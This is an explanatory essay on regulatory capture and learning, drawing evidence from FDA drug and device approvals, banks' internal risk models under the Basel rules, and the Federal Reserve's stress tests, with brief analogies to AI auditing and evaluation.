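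The assumption about pressure is crude, but the behavior of AIDS patients somewhat fits it. Fundraising and political pressure for new AIDS drugs waned after the FDA approved the first, AZT, in 1987, and the next few drugs generally took longer to approve. Patients angry about AZT's price protested at the New York Stock Exchange, not at the FDA.

Carpenter, Zucker and colleagues (2010), in *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*, tested the idea on 1,080 drugs that companies submitted between 1950 and 2006 and the FDA later approved. Throughout the period, later drugs for a given disease waited longer for approval. The study measured order of entry on a logarithmic scale, so moving from first to second counts as much as moving from fifth to tenth. An increase of one standard deviation on this scale, a typical difference between drugs, added 3.6 months to the expected wait.

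The size of the penalty depended heavily on the disease's characteristics, not the firm's. This suggests that patients' demands caused the penalty, since a captured agency would be expected to favor particular companies. But the study left out drugs that never won approval, and the 2004 study had shown how misleading that omission can be when comparing firms.

### Can anyone tell a learning regulator from a captured one?

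Stigler would have seen quick approvals for large firms as a sign that the industry controlled its regulator. Carpenter's model predicts the same thing from a regulator that nobody controls, so the approvals alone can't show which explanation is right, a problem economists call observational equivalence.

Researchers can still test the theories where their predictions differ. If the agency is learning about firms, a firm's size should matter much less after controlling for its past submissions, and its safety record should strongly affect its review times. Familiarity should also matter less if experienced reviewers leave, since their knowledge of the firms goes with them. The advantage of having the first drug for a disease should depend on how well patients are organised, whereas under capture it would depend on how well producers are organised.

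The studies support the prediction about patients, and they support the one about submissions until 1992. But each drug a company submits lets the agency judge its work and also gives the company a chance to make friends there. Ayres and Braithwaite warn that repeated dealings encourage both cooperation and capture, and a count of submissions can't separate the two. Evidence on staff turnover or safety records would be more useful.

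Carpenter doesn't rule out capture at the FDA. In the model, political influence adds to the advantages established firms already have, so both explanations could be partly right. An honest regulator can also seriously harm competition, because a delay that barely affects a large company may ruin a start-up.

Familiarity can also affect who benefits from the regulator's mistakes. Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007), model companies that decide how much to test before they apply. When testing is short, the bad products the regulator approves tend to come from large firms, for which testing is cheaper, and the good products it rejects tend to come from small ones. When testing is long, the pattern reverses.

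The FDA in Carpenter's model may move faster for a firm with a slightly worse record than average, so none of this is quite cooperative regulation. The model implies that an early mover can't win faster treatment just by building a good testing laboratory, because the regulator also has to see enough of the laboratory's results to judge the firm.

### Medical devices, where going first is slower

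The FDA also approves high-risk medical devices. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, found that the first device of its kind spent 7.2 months longer in review than those that followed, an increase of 34 percent, which implies about 28 months for a pioneer and 21 for a follower. Stern roughly estimates that the delay adds at least 7 percent to the total cost of bringing a pioneering device to market. The 2014 version of the paper covers devices approved between 1977 and 2007 and compares each pioneer with its first follower.

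Stern found that pioneers waited because the FDA had not settled how to evaluate their products, and that the novelty of the technology had little to do with it. Drugs are fairly similar to each other, and the FDA has decades of experience judging them, as FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* explains. Devices vary far more. Reviewers who receive the first implantable defibrillator, which shocks a dangerously irregular heart back into rhythm, have to decide what tests to require and what results are good enough. The pioneer waits while they decide, and by the time a competitor applies, they have answered these questions.

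If unclear criteria cause the delay, publishing clear ones should shorten it. Stern studied nine types of device for which the FDA had issued guidance on what an application should contain. Approval times fell by about 40 percent, or 6.1 months, after the guidance came out, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the costs and opportunities of medical tech regulation*. The sample is small, and reviews might have sped up anyway, because the FDA may have published guidance only for devices it already understood well. But the result fits the finding that novelty by itself mattered little.

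Stern also found that small firms were less likely to be pioneers in device markets, perhaps because a long and unpredictable review is harder for them to survive. Rogers, in *Regulating the Innovators* (2025), found that innovation increased after the FDA relaxed its rules for some types of device, especially among smaller and less experienced firms. More companies entered the market, and severe injuries and malfunctions did not become more common. Strict review before sale had apparently held back newcomers more than established firms, whether or not anyone intended it to.

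In both the drug and device results, the regulator takes longer when it knows less, so the results conflict less than they seem to. A drug company benefits when the FDA knows the firm and already has a way to judge the product. A device pioneer may be well known to the agency and still wait while reviewers decide what to ask. Companies that build oversight infrastructure before a regulator has settled its criteria are more like the device pioneers. They might benefit in another way, for example by getting to suggest the tests that later applicants must pass, but Stern measured delay, not whose tests the FDA adopted.

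### Did industry fees buy speed at the cost of safety?

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, which may have weakened the effect of familiarity, let the FDA charge companies substantial fees in return for reviewing their drugs faster. By 2008 the agency was promising to decide on 90 percent of applications within 10 months, or within six for priority drugs. The fees then paid for about half of the $680 million the agency spent on reviewing new drugs. A regulator that depends on the industry for so much of its budget might hesitate to disappoint it. The same worry arises when AI developers pay their own auditors.

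The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) examined 843 applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that every 100 extra staff shortened reviews by 3.3 months. They concluded that the amount of funding for staff mattered much more than its source. If so, Congress could have achieved most of the same speed by funding staff with taxes instead of industry fees. But the fees and the deadlines were introduced together, so it is hard to separate the effect of extra staff from that of the deadlines.

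Patients also wanted faster review, so speed alone is not evidence of capture. The case for capture would be stronger if the FDA had sped up by letting more dangerous drugs through. In March 2008 Carpenter and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. They counted drugs that the FDA withdrew or gave a "black box" warning, its most serious kind.

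The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the figures, as Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* describes. In July, Carpenter admitted to having missed four or five warnings, but said the FDA's records had errors as well. The corrected figures, for drugs approved between 1993 and 2005, appear in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*:

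| | Approved near a deadline | Other drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of drugs | 88 | 226 |
| Serious safety problems, original study | 14% | 3% |
| Serious safety problems, corrected study | 15% | 5% |

The gap remained after the correction, but it rests on about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few more errors could change it a lot. It could also have arisen without any rushing. Reviewers probably take longest over drugs with worrying trial results, so these drugs would tend to reach the deadline and to cause trouble later. An FDA official pointed out that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Because every drug studied came after 1992, the comparison can show only whether deadlines were risky, not whether drugs became more dangerous once companies started paying.

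In 2012, Carpenter and three co-authors again linked time pressure to safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed their analysis in *Time Enough for Safety*. Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had answered the 2008 study, so the agency was partly defending its own record. The evidence up to 2012 gives some reason to worry about hurried decisions near a deadline, but it is too weak to show that industry money made the FDA careless.

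## What happened when banks' own risk models became the rule?

The FDA relies on companies' tests but decides for itself whether to approve a drug, while bank supervisors have given some banks a more direct part in their own regulation. A bank has to fund some of its business with capital, mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Capital is expensive, so banks usually prefer to hold less of it. In 1996 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of supervisors and central bankers from rich countries, agreed that a bank could use an internal model, meaning its own statistical model of its losses, to work out how much capital its trading required. The bank needed its supervisor's permission to do this.

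Banks built their risk models for their own use years before any supervisor accepted them. Researchers can check how the arrangement worked by comparing the risks that banks reported with the losses that followed.

### Value-at-risk and RiskMetrics

The trading models estimate value-at-risk, a loss that a bank should exceed only rarely over a given period. If a bank's one-day value-at-risk is $10 million at 99 percent confidence, it should lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in 100. The figure doesn't show how much more the bank could lose on such a day.

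Regulators helped invent value-at-risk. In 1980 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began requiring securities firms to hold enough capital to cover, with 95 percent confidence, the losses they might suffer in the 30 days it would take to wind them up. Holton (2002), in *History of Value-at-Risk*, calls this a rudimentary value-at-risk measure. Firms got used to the calculation and soon adapted it for their own use.

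In the late 1980s, J.P. Morgan built a system to measure risk across the whole bank. Each day, its trading units e-mailed in how sensitive their positions were to several hundred prices and rates. The bank combined these sensitivities with historical data on how the prices moved together to calculate its value-at-risk. From 1990, it included that figure in a report for a daily 4:15 pm meeting and sent a copy to the chairman, Dennis Weatherstone.

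Weatherstone later led a study of derivatives for the Group of 30, a body of senior financiers, officials and academics. Its 1993 report recommended value-at-risk to the whole industry. J.P. Morgan was still ahead of most competitors at the time. A survey for the group found that only 30 percent of 80 dealers used the measure to support limits on their trading.

At a research conference that year, J.P. Morgan's clients saw the system and asked to buy or lease it. The bank didn't sell software, so Till Guldimann, who ran its research for clients, suggested giving the method away. The bank released RiskMetrics in October 1994. According to *Return to RiskMetrics* (2001), it consisted of a fifty-page technical document and free data on about twenty markets. The bank promoted it through a public relations firm, which placed advertisements, and a staff tour of several cities. Holton thinks RiskMetrics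 was not a technical breakthrough but mattered because it made value-at-risk widely known. By this account, J.P. Morgan published its method to please clients, and any effect on regulators was a by-product.

### How banks changed the Basel Committee's mind

The committee's first proposal, in April 1993, set fixed percentages for each type of holding, such as 8 percent for general movements in share prices, and added up the results. It did not use banks' models, and although it partly recognised hedging, where one position offsets another, it ignored diversification. If two unrelated positions each have a value-at-risk of $10 million and their results follow a bell curve, their combined value-at-risk is about $14 million, because they seldom both do badly on the same day. The committee's method would count them as $20 million.

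Banks whose models already allowed for diversification called the proposal a step backwards. In April 1995 the Basel Committee issued a new proposal that let banks choose between the fixed percentages and their own models. Its *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) describes this change as a response to the industry's request.

This is strong evidence of standards influence, because one draft predates the banks' request, another follows it, and the regulator gives the request as its reason for the change. RiskMetrics came out between the two drafts, but the banks' complaints are probably enough to explain the change.

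Banks won less in the next round of comments. The committee let them count diversification across broad categories, such as shares and currencies, which the 1995 draft had not allowed. But it refused to lower a safety multiplier that many banks thought too high. It also kept a minimum charge for specific risk, the risk that one company's shares or bonds fall for reasons specific to that company. A bank's model could not reduce this charge below half the standard amount. The committee noted that banks had offered little evidence that their models captured specific risk in bonds.

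The Basel Committee later backed down on that minimum, as Open Risk Manual's *BCBS 24 A* records. Its *Modifications to the Market Risk Amendment* instead set a higher multiplier for models that failed to capture defaults and other sudden events.

In December 1996, the Basel Committee (1996) reported that tests on major banks' actual portfolios generally produced a lower capital requirement under the banks' own models than under the fixed percentages. The Committee considered this a proper reward for diversifying and building a sound model. Hendricks and Hirtle (1997), in *Bank Capital Requirements for Market Risk*, argued that the models should match capital more closely to a bank's real risks and help supervisors compare banks. These are plausible public benefits, so the lower requirement alone doesn't show that banks had captured their regulators.

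### How an estimate becomes a capital requirement

The 1996 rules use value-at-risk over ten trading days at 99 percent confidence. A bank's capital for general market risk is

max(yesterday's value-at-risk, m × average value-at-risk over the past 60 business days),

where the multiplier m is at least 3.

Suppose a bank's one-day value-at-risk was $14 million yesterday and has averaged $10 million over the past 60 days. Under the rules, the bank can convert these to ten-day figures by multiplying by the square root of ten, about 3.16, which gives $44 million for yesterday and $31.6 million for the average. The bank must hold the larger of yesterday's figure and three times the average, which here is $95 million.

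Some banks argued that their models were precise enough to need no multiplier. The committee replied that markets produce extreme losses more often than the usual bell curve implies, and that volatility can change abruptly. The models also usually measure end-of-day positions and miss the risks traders take earlier in the day.

To discourage banks from using poor models, the committee adopted a check called backtesting, which many of them already ran. The bank counts its exceptions, the days on which it lost more than its one-day value-at-risk, over the past 250 trading days. An accurate model should produce two or three. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996) sets out how the multiplier rises with the count. For the bank in the example, the requirement would be:

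| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | $95 million |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | $108 million |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | $111 million |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | $115 million |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | $119 million |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | $122 million |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | $126 million |

Chance strongly affects these counts. About 11 percent of accurate models will have five or more exceptions in a year, so a bank in the yellow zone can avoid the increase by showing that its model is sound. If trading results follow a bell curve, a bank whose model understates its risk by 12 percent still has a 44 percent chance of staying in the green zone.

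The penalty is also mild. Suppose the bank's true value-at-risk is $10 million but it reports $7 million. Its capital requirement falls from $95 million to $66 million. It can expect about 13 exceptions a year, which puts it in the red zone, but raising the multiplier to four only brings the requirement up to $89 million. The committee had chosen the increases to bring a faulty model roughly back to the 99 percent standard, so a bank that understates its risk mostly loses the reduction in its requirement, some months later. The supervisor's power to stop the bank from using the model altogether is a stronger deterrent.

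### Basel II extends the idea to loans

The committee's first agreement on capital, Basel I (1988), treated nearly all loans to companies alike. It gave them a risk weight of 100 percent and required banks to hold capital equal to 8 percent of the weighted amount. A $10 million loan required $800,000 in capital, whether the borrower was solid or struggling. A bank could therefore earn more interest by lending to a struggling company without holding extra capital.

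Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let approved banks use internal ratings instead. The bank estimates each borrower's probability of default within a year. Banks on the advanced version also estimate how much they would lose in a default and how much the borrower would owe at that point. The committee's formula converts these estimates into a risk weight. For a typical large corporate loan, lowering the estimated probability of default from 1.5 percent to 0.8 percent lowers the risk weight from about 90 percent to 75 percent. On a $10 million loan, this reduces the required capital from $720,000 to $600,000.

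Banks needed oversight infrastructure to qualify to use their own models. German supervisors approved a model only if the bank had already used it internally for at least three years. In one sample of 1,603 German banks, 45 applied, and these large banks made about half of the loans. The committee had set the formula so that banks using their own models would have slightly lower capital requirements on average, to compensate them for the cost of the models.

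Checking a loan model is much harder than checking a trading model. A trading desk produces a profit or loss every day that can be used to check its model, but a company with a 1 percent chance of default will probably survive the year whether the bank estimated that chance at 1 percent or 0.5 percent. Many banks have more than 100 models with thousands of parameters. Supervisors have to review them all and depend on the bank for most of the information.

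### Did German banks understate the risk of their loans?

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses a sample of 1,603 banks from the German central bank's register of large loans. Banks moved to internal ratings one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. So for several years, two banks could lend to the same company and both estimate its probability of default, while only one bank's estimate affected how much capital it had to hold.

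For the same company in the same year, banks' risk estimates were 22 to 29 percent lower when they affected capital requirements than when they didn't. For a typical borrower, this reduced required capital by 12.5 to 17.5 percent. Because the estimates are for the same company, the gap can't be explained by banks moving their safest borrowers to the model-based rules first.

The lower estimates were also less accurate. These figures cover loans from the 45 banks between 2008 and 2012:

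| | Estimate did not yet affect capital | Estimate affected capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated probability of default | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Actual default rate, range over the years | 1.9% to 2.6% | 2.1% to 3.0% |
| Average interest rate | 7.9% | 8.8% |

If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the loans under internal ratings, 76 percent more than they had to hold. The recession can't easily explain the gap, because the same banks' other estimates were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans they had reported as safer, which suggests they knew the risks. The gap was largest where a bank had the most to gain, such as when it was short of capital.

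The errors did not necessarily come from fraud. Banks did not lower their risk estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to internal ratings, but the errors were worse for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for doing well on it. A bank might, for instance, lend more to the kinds of company whose risk its model underestimates, without anyone altering an estimate.

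The banks with models also increased their lending by about 9 percent relative to the banks without them. Because their own requirements fell, these early investors gained on smaller competitors that could not afford the same infrastructure. This partly resembles raising rivals' costs, though no one else's requirements rose.

### Different ratings for the same loan

In the United States, several banks often share one large loan, called a syndicated loan. *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared how 15 very large banks rated the same loans between 2010 and 2013. For 14,870 loans, it measured how far each bank's estimate was from the median for that loan.

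One bank's estimates of default risk were on average 25 percent below the median, and another's were 69 percent above it. Banks with less capital reported lower risk. When a bank's main capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its estimates were about 0.07 percentage points lower, compared with a median estimate of only 0.7 percent. Across whole portfolios, the gap in estimates between banks with little capital and banks with plenty was as large as one percentage point. Plosser and Santos calculate that this bias could improve a typical loan portfolio's capital ratio by up to a third. The slides for *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* describe the same bias as a reduction of up to 20 percent in risk-weighted assets, the loan total to which the capital requirement applies.

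The pattern also held for individual banks over time, so lasting optimism among banks with little capital can't fully explain it. It was weaker for publicly traded borrowers, where outsiders could more easily have noticed an implausible rating. The estimates from banks with little capital were also worse at explaining the interest rates those banks charged, as if the people setting prices had used information that wasn't in the model.

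The study compares banks with each other, so it can't show whose estimates were right. Some were also still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet determine their official requirements. Those banks had less reason to skew them than the German banks did, although they could expect the estimates to count later.

### Trading losses that exceeded the estimates

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, used the exceptions that banks disclosed, meaning the days when a bank lost more than its reported value-at-risk. Counting exceptions is useful because the count should not depend on how much risk a bank takes. A bank that takes large risks but models them accurately will report a high value-at-risk, and still lose more than that on only one day in 100.

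The study covered 16 large American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2013. With about 63 trading days in a quarter, an accurate model should produce 0.63 exceptions. The average was 0.54, which looks excellent but hides a large change over time:

| Period | Exceptions per bank per quarter |
|---|---|
| Expected from an accurate model | 0.63 |
| 2002 to 2006 | 0.09 |
| 2007 to 2009 | 1.52 |
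| 2010 to 2013 | 0.15 |

In quiet years, banks had little need to save capital and apparently overstated their risk. The models then failed during the financial crisis, when supervisors most needed them.

Most of the crisis exceptions could be honest mistakes, since markets became far more volatile than the historical data suggested. To separate mistakes from deliberate underreporting of risk, Begley and colleagues compared banks with one another in the same quarter and each bank with its own average. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, an increase of about twice the overall average.

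The study also compared banks just above and just below the border between the green and yellow zones. A bank with four exceptions has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, which would bring a higher multiplier and closer scrutiny. A bank that has just crossed the border already faces much of that penalty, so it has less to lose from understating its risk. Banks just above the border had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it. Part of this difference could be because a bank with a bad model keeps having exceptions until it fixes the model. But the link with low equity was also stronger just above the border, which a bad model doesn't explain as easily.

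Banks could lower their risk estimates through many legitimate modelling choices. *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks* (Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova) found that reported risk varied systematically with the simulation method and the amount of historical data a bank chose, and that banks with low equity chose less conservative methods. A supervisor could approve each choice as reasonable and still end up with an estimate that was too low.

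The amounts at stake were substantial but not enormous. In 2008, the capital requirement based on value-at-risk averaged about $1.7 billion, or 4 percent of core capital, for the banks studied by Begley and colleagues. They provide the strongest evidence that banks understate risk in their models when capital is scarce, because they could check the banks' estimates against losses within months. The German study gives the best evidence that the rule itself changed the estimates.

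### JPMorgan and the London Whale

JPMorgan, which had popularised value-at-risk, later provided the best-known example of a model lowering reported risk. In January 2012, its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, was building up a huge position in credit derivatives (contracts that pay out if borrowers default) and exceeding its value-at-risk limit. The bank then approved a new model, which cut the office's reported value-at-risk from $132 million to $66 million, according to a 2013 US Senate report. The office was back within its limit and kept adding to the position.

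Staff ran the new model on spreadsheets and copied data between them by hand. The bank's inquiry found a calculation error that made prices look less volatile than they were. JPMorgan went back to the old model in May. It first put the loss at $2 billion, and GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* said this loss had shattered an already fragile trust in the industry. The loss later reached about $6.2 billion. The trader, Bruno Iksil, became known as the London Whale because the position was so large.

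One case can't show how often this happens, and the error in the spreadsheet may have been an accident. But the case does show how hard it is to tell an accidental error from a deliberate one, since the bank had a strong reason to welcome a model that halved its reported risk and less reason to look for the mistake.

### Did large banks capture Basel II?

Two political scientists reached different conclusions about Basel II in the same journal in 2012. Ranjit Lall, in *From Failure to Failure*, argues that large international banks shaped the rules to their own advantage, at the expense of smaller banks and those in emerging markets. He thinks timing was crucial. The large banks had personal connections to the Basel Committee and learned of its plans early, so they could influence the basic design. Other groups got involved later, when the main decisions were hard to reverse.

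Kevin Young, in *Transnational Regulatory Capture?*, examined lobbying records and interviewed regulators and lobbyists. He agrees that banks had extensive access to the committee and lobbied it heavily, but finds that their influence varied widely and that they often failed to get what they wanted. He thinks accounts of capture tend to mistake access for influence.

| | Lall | Young |
|---|---|---|
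| Main question | Who gained from the final agreement, and why? | How often did lobbying change the committee's decisions? |
| Finding | Large banks gained at others' expense | Banks' influence was uneven and often overstated |
| Role of access | Early access let large banks shape the design | Access was extensive but often achieved little |

Both can be partly right. In 1996, banks won the main argument, that their models should count, and then lost several arguments about how much they should count. A bank could lose most of the later arguments and still benefit overall, because the principle mattered more than the details. The committee also held firm on an important part of Basel II. Banks supply the estimates for each borrower, but the committee wrote the formula. It chose not to let the capital requirement for a loan depend on what else was in the bank's portfolio, because it thought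 that would be too complex for most banks and supervisors.

Carpenter and Moss would want evidence that policy moved away from the public interest. The German results come close to providing it, because the regulators had stated their aim. They designed the formula on the assumption that banks' estimates would match actual defaults, and the banks ended up with much less capital than accurate estimates would have required. But the banks' behavior under the rule doesn't show how the rule came about. A committee could have adopted internal models in good faith and underestimated how banks would respond.

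Information capture fits the evidence better than classic capture. The committee could not easily judge the risk of each bank's loans and trades itself, so it adopted the industry's way of measuring risk and relied on the industry's numbers. It kept the multiplier and the backtests because it saw some of the danger in this. For loans, it had no check as quick as counting daily exceptions, and the approval process did not prevent the gap that appeared in Germany.

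### The Basel III output floor

After the financial crisis, the committee tightened the rules again in the Basel III reforms. In December 2017 it agreed on an output floor, which limits how much a bank can gain from all its models combined. The bank's own total for its risk-weighted assets can't be lower than 72.5 percent of the total calculated with the standard risk weights.

Suppose a bank's risk-weighted assets come to $100 billion under the standard weights and $60 billion under its own models. Without the floor, it needs 8 percent of $60 billion, or $4.8 billion of capital. With the floor, it needs 8 percent of $72.5 billion, or $5.8 billion, and understating its risks further would not lower that requirement.

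The floor revives the idea behind the minimum charge for specific risk, which the committee adopted in 1996 and then dropped. Behn and colleagues think their results support such limits. But a floor also brings back some of Basel I's problems. A bank whose capital requirement is set by the floor has less reason to improve its models. It can also earn more by lending to riskier borrowers without needing more capital, if the standard weights are the same for them as for safer borrowers. A bank whose models put its requirement well above the floor can still underestimate its risks to reduce that requirement.

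Governments have been slow to apply it:

- **European Union:** The floor took effect in January 2025 at 50 percent and rises in steps to 72.5 percent in 2030. It stands at 55 percent in 2026, so it would not yet affect the bank in the example.
- **United Kingdom:** The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, postponed its version to January 2027.
- **United States:** Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, large banks' models have not been able to take their requirements below the generally applicable minimum, which is a stricter limit than 72.5 percent. In 2023, regulators proposed to stop using banks' own models for credit risk, and the banks campaigned hard against the plan. The agencies proposed a new package of capital rules on March 19, 2026, according to a law firm's summary published by Columbia Law School.

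## Did stress tests run by the supervisor keep banks at a distance?

After banks' own models failed in the financial crisis, American regulators began estimating large banks' losses themselves. In a supervisory stress test, the supervisor invents a severe recession and uses its own models to estimate how much each bank would lose in it, based on data the bank supplies about its loans and securities. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, led the first such test in 2009, although it relied on the banks for more of the work than it did in later tests.

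### What banks' own stress tests missed

Banks ran stress tests long before 2009, and the 1996 Basel rules required them of any bank that used an internal model for trading. Unlike value-at-risk, a stress test estimates what a bank would lose in a specific event, such as a 20 percent fall in house prices, however unlikely the event seems.

In autumn 2007, as losses on American mortgages spread, supervisors from several countries compared how major financial firms were coping. Their report, *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (Senior Supervisors Group, 2008), found that the firms that did better measured the same risk in several ways, changed their assumptions quickly as markets moved, and shared information across departments. Before the crisis, some risk managers had struggled to get executives to pay attention to scenarios with large price falls.

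The supervisors already knew which firms had lost money when they judged the firms' practices, so hindsight may have made the more successful firms look wiser than they were. But the difficulty with executives is easy to believe, because a bank that acted on a frightening scenario would have had to give up profitable business while its competitors carried on.

### The 2009 test

By early 2009, investors no longer trusted the capital figures that banks reported. The Fed's chairman, Bernanke (2009), in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, described the response as an unprecedented, simultaneous review of the 19 largest American banking groups. It took about ten weeks:

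1. Supervisors wrote two scenarios, one close to current forecasts and one harsher. In the harsher one, house prices fell 22 percent in 2009 and unemployment averaged 10.3 percent in 2010.
2. Each bank estimated its losses over two years for each type of loan. Supervisors gave the banks ranges of plausible loss rates, compared their answers and adjusted them.
3. Supervisors estimated how much income and reserves each bank would have to absorb the losses.
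4. They compared the capital left at the end of 2010 with a target. Common equity, the part of capital that belongs to ordinary shareholders, had to be at least 4 percent of risk-weighted assets.
5. The Fed published the results for each bank on 7 May.
6. Banks that fell short had until 8 June to produce a plan and until 9 November to carry it out.

Suppose a bank has $500 billion of risk-weighted assets and $30 billion of common equity, or 6 percent. In the harsher scenario it loses $40 billion and earns $25 billion, which leaves it with $15 billion of equity, or 3 percent. It has to raise $5 billion to reach the target.

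The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) estimated that the 19 banks would lose about $600 billion in the harsher scenario. Their loan losses would reach 9.1 percent over two years, a higher rate than in the 1930s. Ten of the banks needed more capital and were $185 billion short at the end of 2008. Asset sales, share conversions and early earnings in 2009 had since covered $110 billion, leaving $75 billion. Bank of America alone needed almost $34 billion.

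The supervisors were fairly close to the banks in this first test. The banks made the initial estimates, and The Wall Street Journal reported that several of them had persuaded the Fed to reduce their capital shortfalls before it published the results. Some of those changes may have corrected real mistakes, and the Fed still publicly told more than half of the country's largest banks that they needed more capital, which a regulator that depended on their word would have been unlikely to do.

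Public money made it easier for the supervisor to be frank about bad results. Announcing that a bank is short of capital can start the very panic a supervisor wants to prevent, so a regulator without such money would have had a stronger reason to keep bad results quiet. The Treasury had promised to supply capital to tested banks that could not raise enough privately, which the Federal Reserve (2009) called a bridge to private capital. Nine of the ten banks that were short of capital managed without new government money. The exception was GMAC, a car-loan company, which received it through a different programme.

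### When passing the numbers was not enough

The Fed made its stress tests annual in 2011. It collected detailed data on banks' loans and built its own models, so a bank's optimism about its borrowers no longer affected its official result. Hirtle and Lehnert, two Fed economists, argued that routine tests could substantially change how supervision works. They also thought much depended on the philosophy behind the models, which had received less attention than the choice of scenarios.

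The Fed also reviewed each bank's plans to pay dividends and buy back shares. It could reject a plan if the bank's capital fell too low in the test. It could also reject one because it thought the bank's risk management was too weak, even if the bank's capital held up. The Fed called this a qualitative objection, and issued eleven of them between 2013 and 2018:

| Year | Banks that received a qualitative objection |
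|---|---|
| 2013 | BB&T, Ally (which also failed on the numbers) |
| 2014 | Citigroup, HSBC North America, RBS Citizens, Santander Holdings USA |
| 2015 | Deutsche Bank Trust Corporation, Santander Holdings USA |
| 2016 | Deutsche Bank Trust Corporation, Santander Holdings USA |
| 2017 | None |
| 2018 | DB USA Corporation (Deutsche Bank) |

*Stress testing convergence* (2016) reviews the 2015 round, in which no bank failed on quantitative grounds. Deutsche Bank's American arm failed even though its projected capital ratios were among the highest of any bank tested.

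Heavy investment in risk systems did not guarantee a pass. Eight of the eleven objections went to American arms of foreign banks, whose parents had large risk departments and used internal models at home. JPMorgan got only conditional approval in 2013, the year after its London Whale trading losses, and had to submit a new plan. The Fed was checking whether a bank could project losses across its own business in an American recession, and a model built for another purpose probably didn't help much. But most of the large American banks passed every year, and Citigroup passed in 2015 after working on the faults the Fed had found. Investment may well have helped, but the Fed's results don't include what each bank spent, so they can't confirm it.

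These objections are good evidence against information capture, because the Fed reviewed the methods of some of the world's best-known banks and publicly declared those methods inadequate.

The Fed exempted smaller, simpler banks from qualitative objections in 2017 and began phasing them out for the rest in 2019. Under the 2019 rule, a bank generally became exempt after four annual reviews if it passed the fourth. This resembles cooperative regulation, because a bank had to earn the lighter treatment and examiners still checked its risk management in private. In *Stress Tests and Policy*, Feldberg and Metrick recommended a different balance for normal times, with supervisors emphasising risk management and being wary of forcing rapid changes in individual banks' capital.

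The Fed instead tied capital more closely to the test. Since 2020, each large bank has had to hold a stress capital buffer on top of its minimum capital. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) gives the formula:

buffer = max(projected fall in capital ratio + four quarters of dividends, 2.5%).

If the test projects that a bank's capital ratio will fall by 3 percentage points, and its dividends equal another 0.5 points, its buffer is 3.5 percent of risk-weighted assets, or $35 billion for a bank with $1 trillion of those assets. A change in the Fed's models that lowered the projected fall by one point would reduce the buffer to $25 billion.

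### The argument over secret models

For years the Fed described its models only in outline. It published each year's scenario after the date of the balance sheets it was testing, so banks couldn't rearrange their holdings to suit the scenario.

Suppose the Fed's model applies a 4 percent loss rate to mortgage lending in a recession, wherever the house is. A bank's own analysts think the rate is 2 percent in one region and 8 percent in another, where borrowers also pay higher interest. If the bank moves $10 billion of lending from the safer region to the riskier one, the loss they expect in a recession rises from $200 million to $800 million. The test still shows $400 million, and the bank earns more in the meantime. The bank can plan this only if it knows the model leaves out regions. If every bank can see the model, they may all move lending into the same region.

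Fed governor Michael Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, predicts that banks will shift into assets whose risks the Fed's published models underestimate, and will briefly adopt hedges that they could not keep up in a real crisis. He also worries that banks will neglect their own risk management and concentrate on the Fed's models, producing a "model monoculture" in which they all have the same blind spots.

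The case for disclosure is also strong. A bank that has to hold another $10 billion because of a secret model can't tell whether the model contains a mistake. The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest American banks, points to research suggesting that different modelling assumptions can produce significantly different results. A supporter of disclosure argued in a Federal Reserve (2025) statement that openness would build confidence in the test's fairness and that public feedback would improve the models. Outside researchers could also find errors that favour banks, which the banks have no reason to report.

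Much of the disagreement is about what the test is for. Secrecy is easier to defend when a test helps supervisors find weaknesses than when it automatically sets a legal requirement. (AI evaluators face a similar choice over whether to publish their test questions.) Barr would prefer nonbinding tests and higher minimum capital requirements, according to American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks*. Banks would then gain less from gaming the test and have less need to see the models, but they would also have to accept the higher minimums, which may explain why the idea has not persuaded them.

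### Could banks predict the results anyway?

Secrecy protects a stress test only if banks can't work out the results themselves. Glasserman and Tangirala (2015), in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, examined four rounds of published results and found that they had become more predictable. Projected losses in 2013 and 2014 were nearly perfectly correlated for banks that took part in both years.

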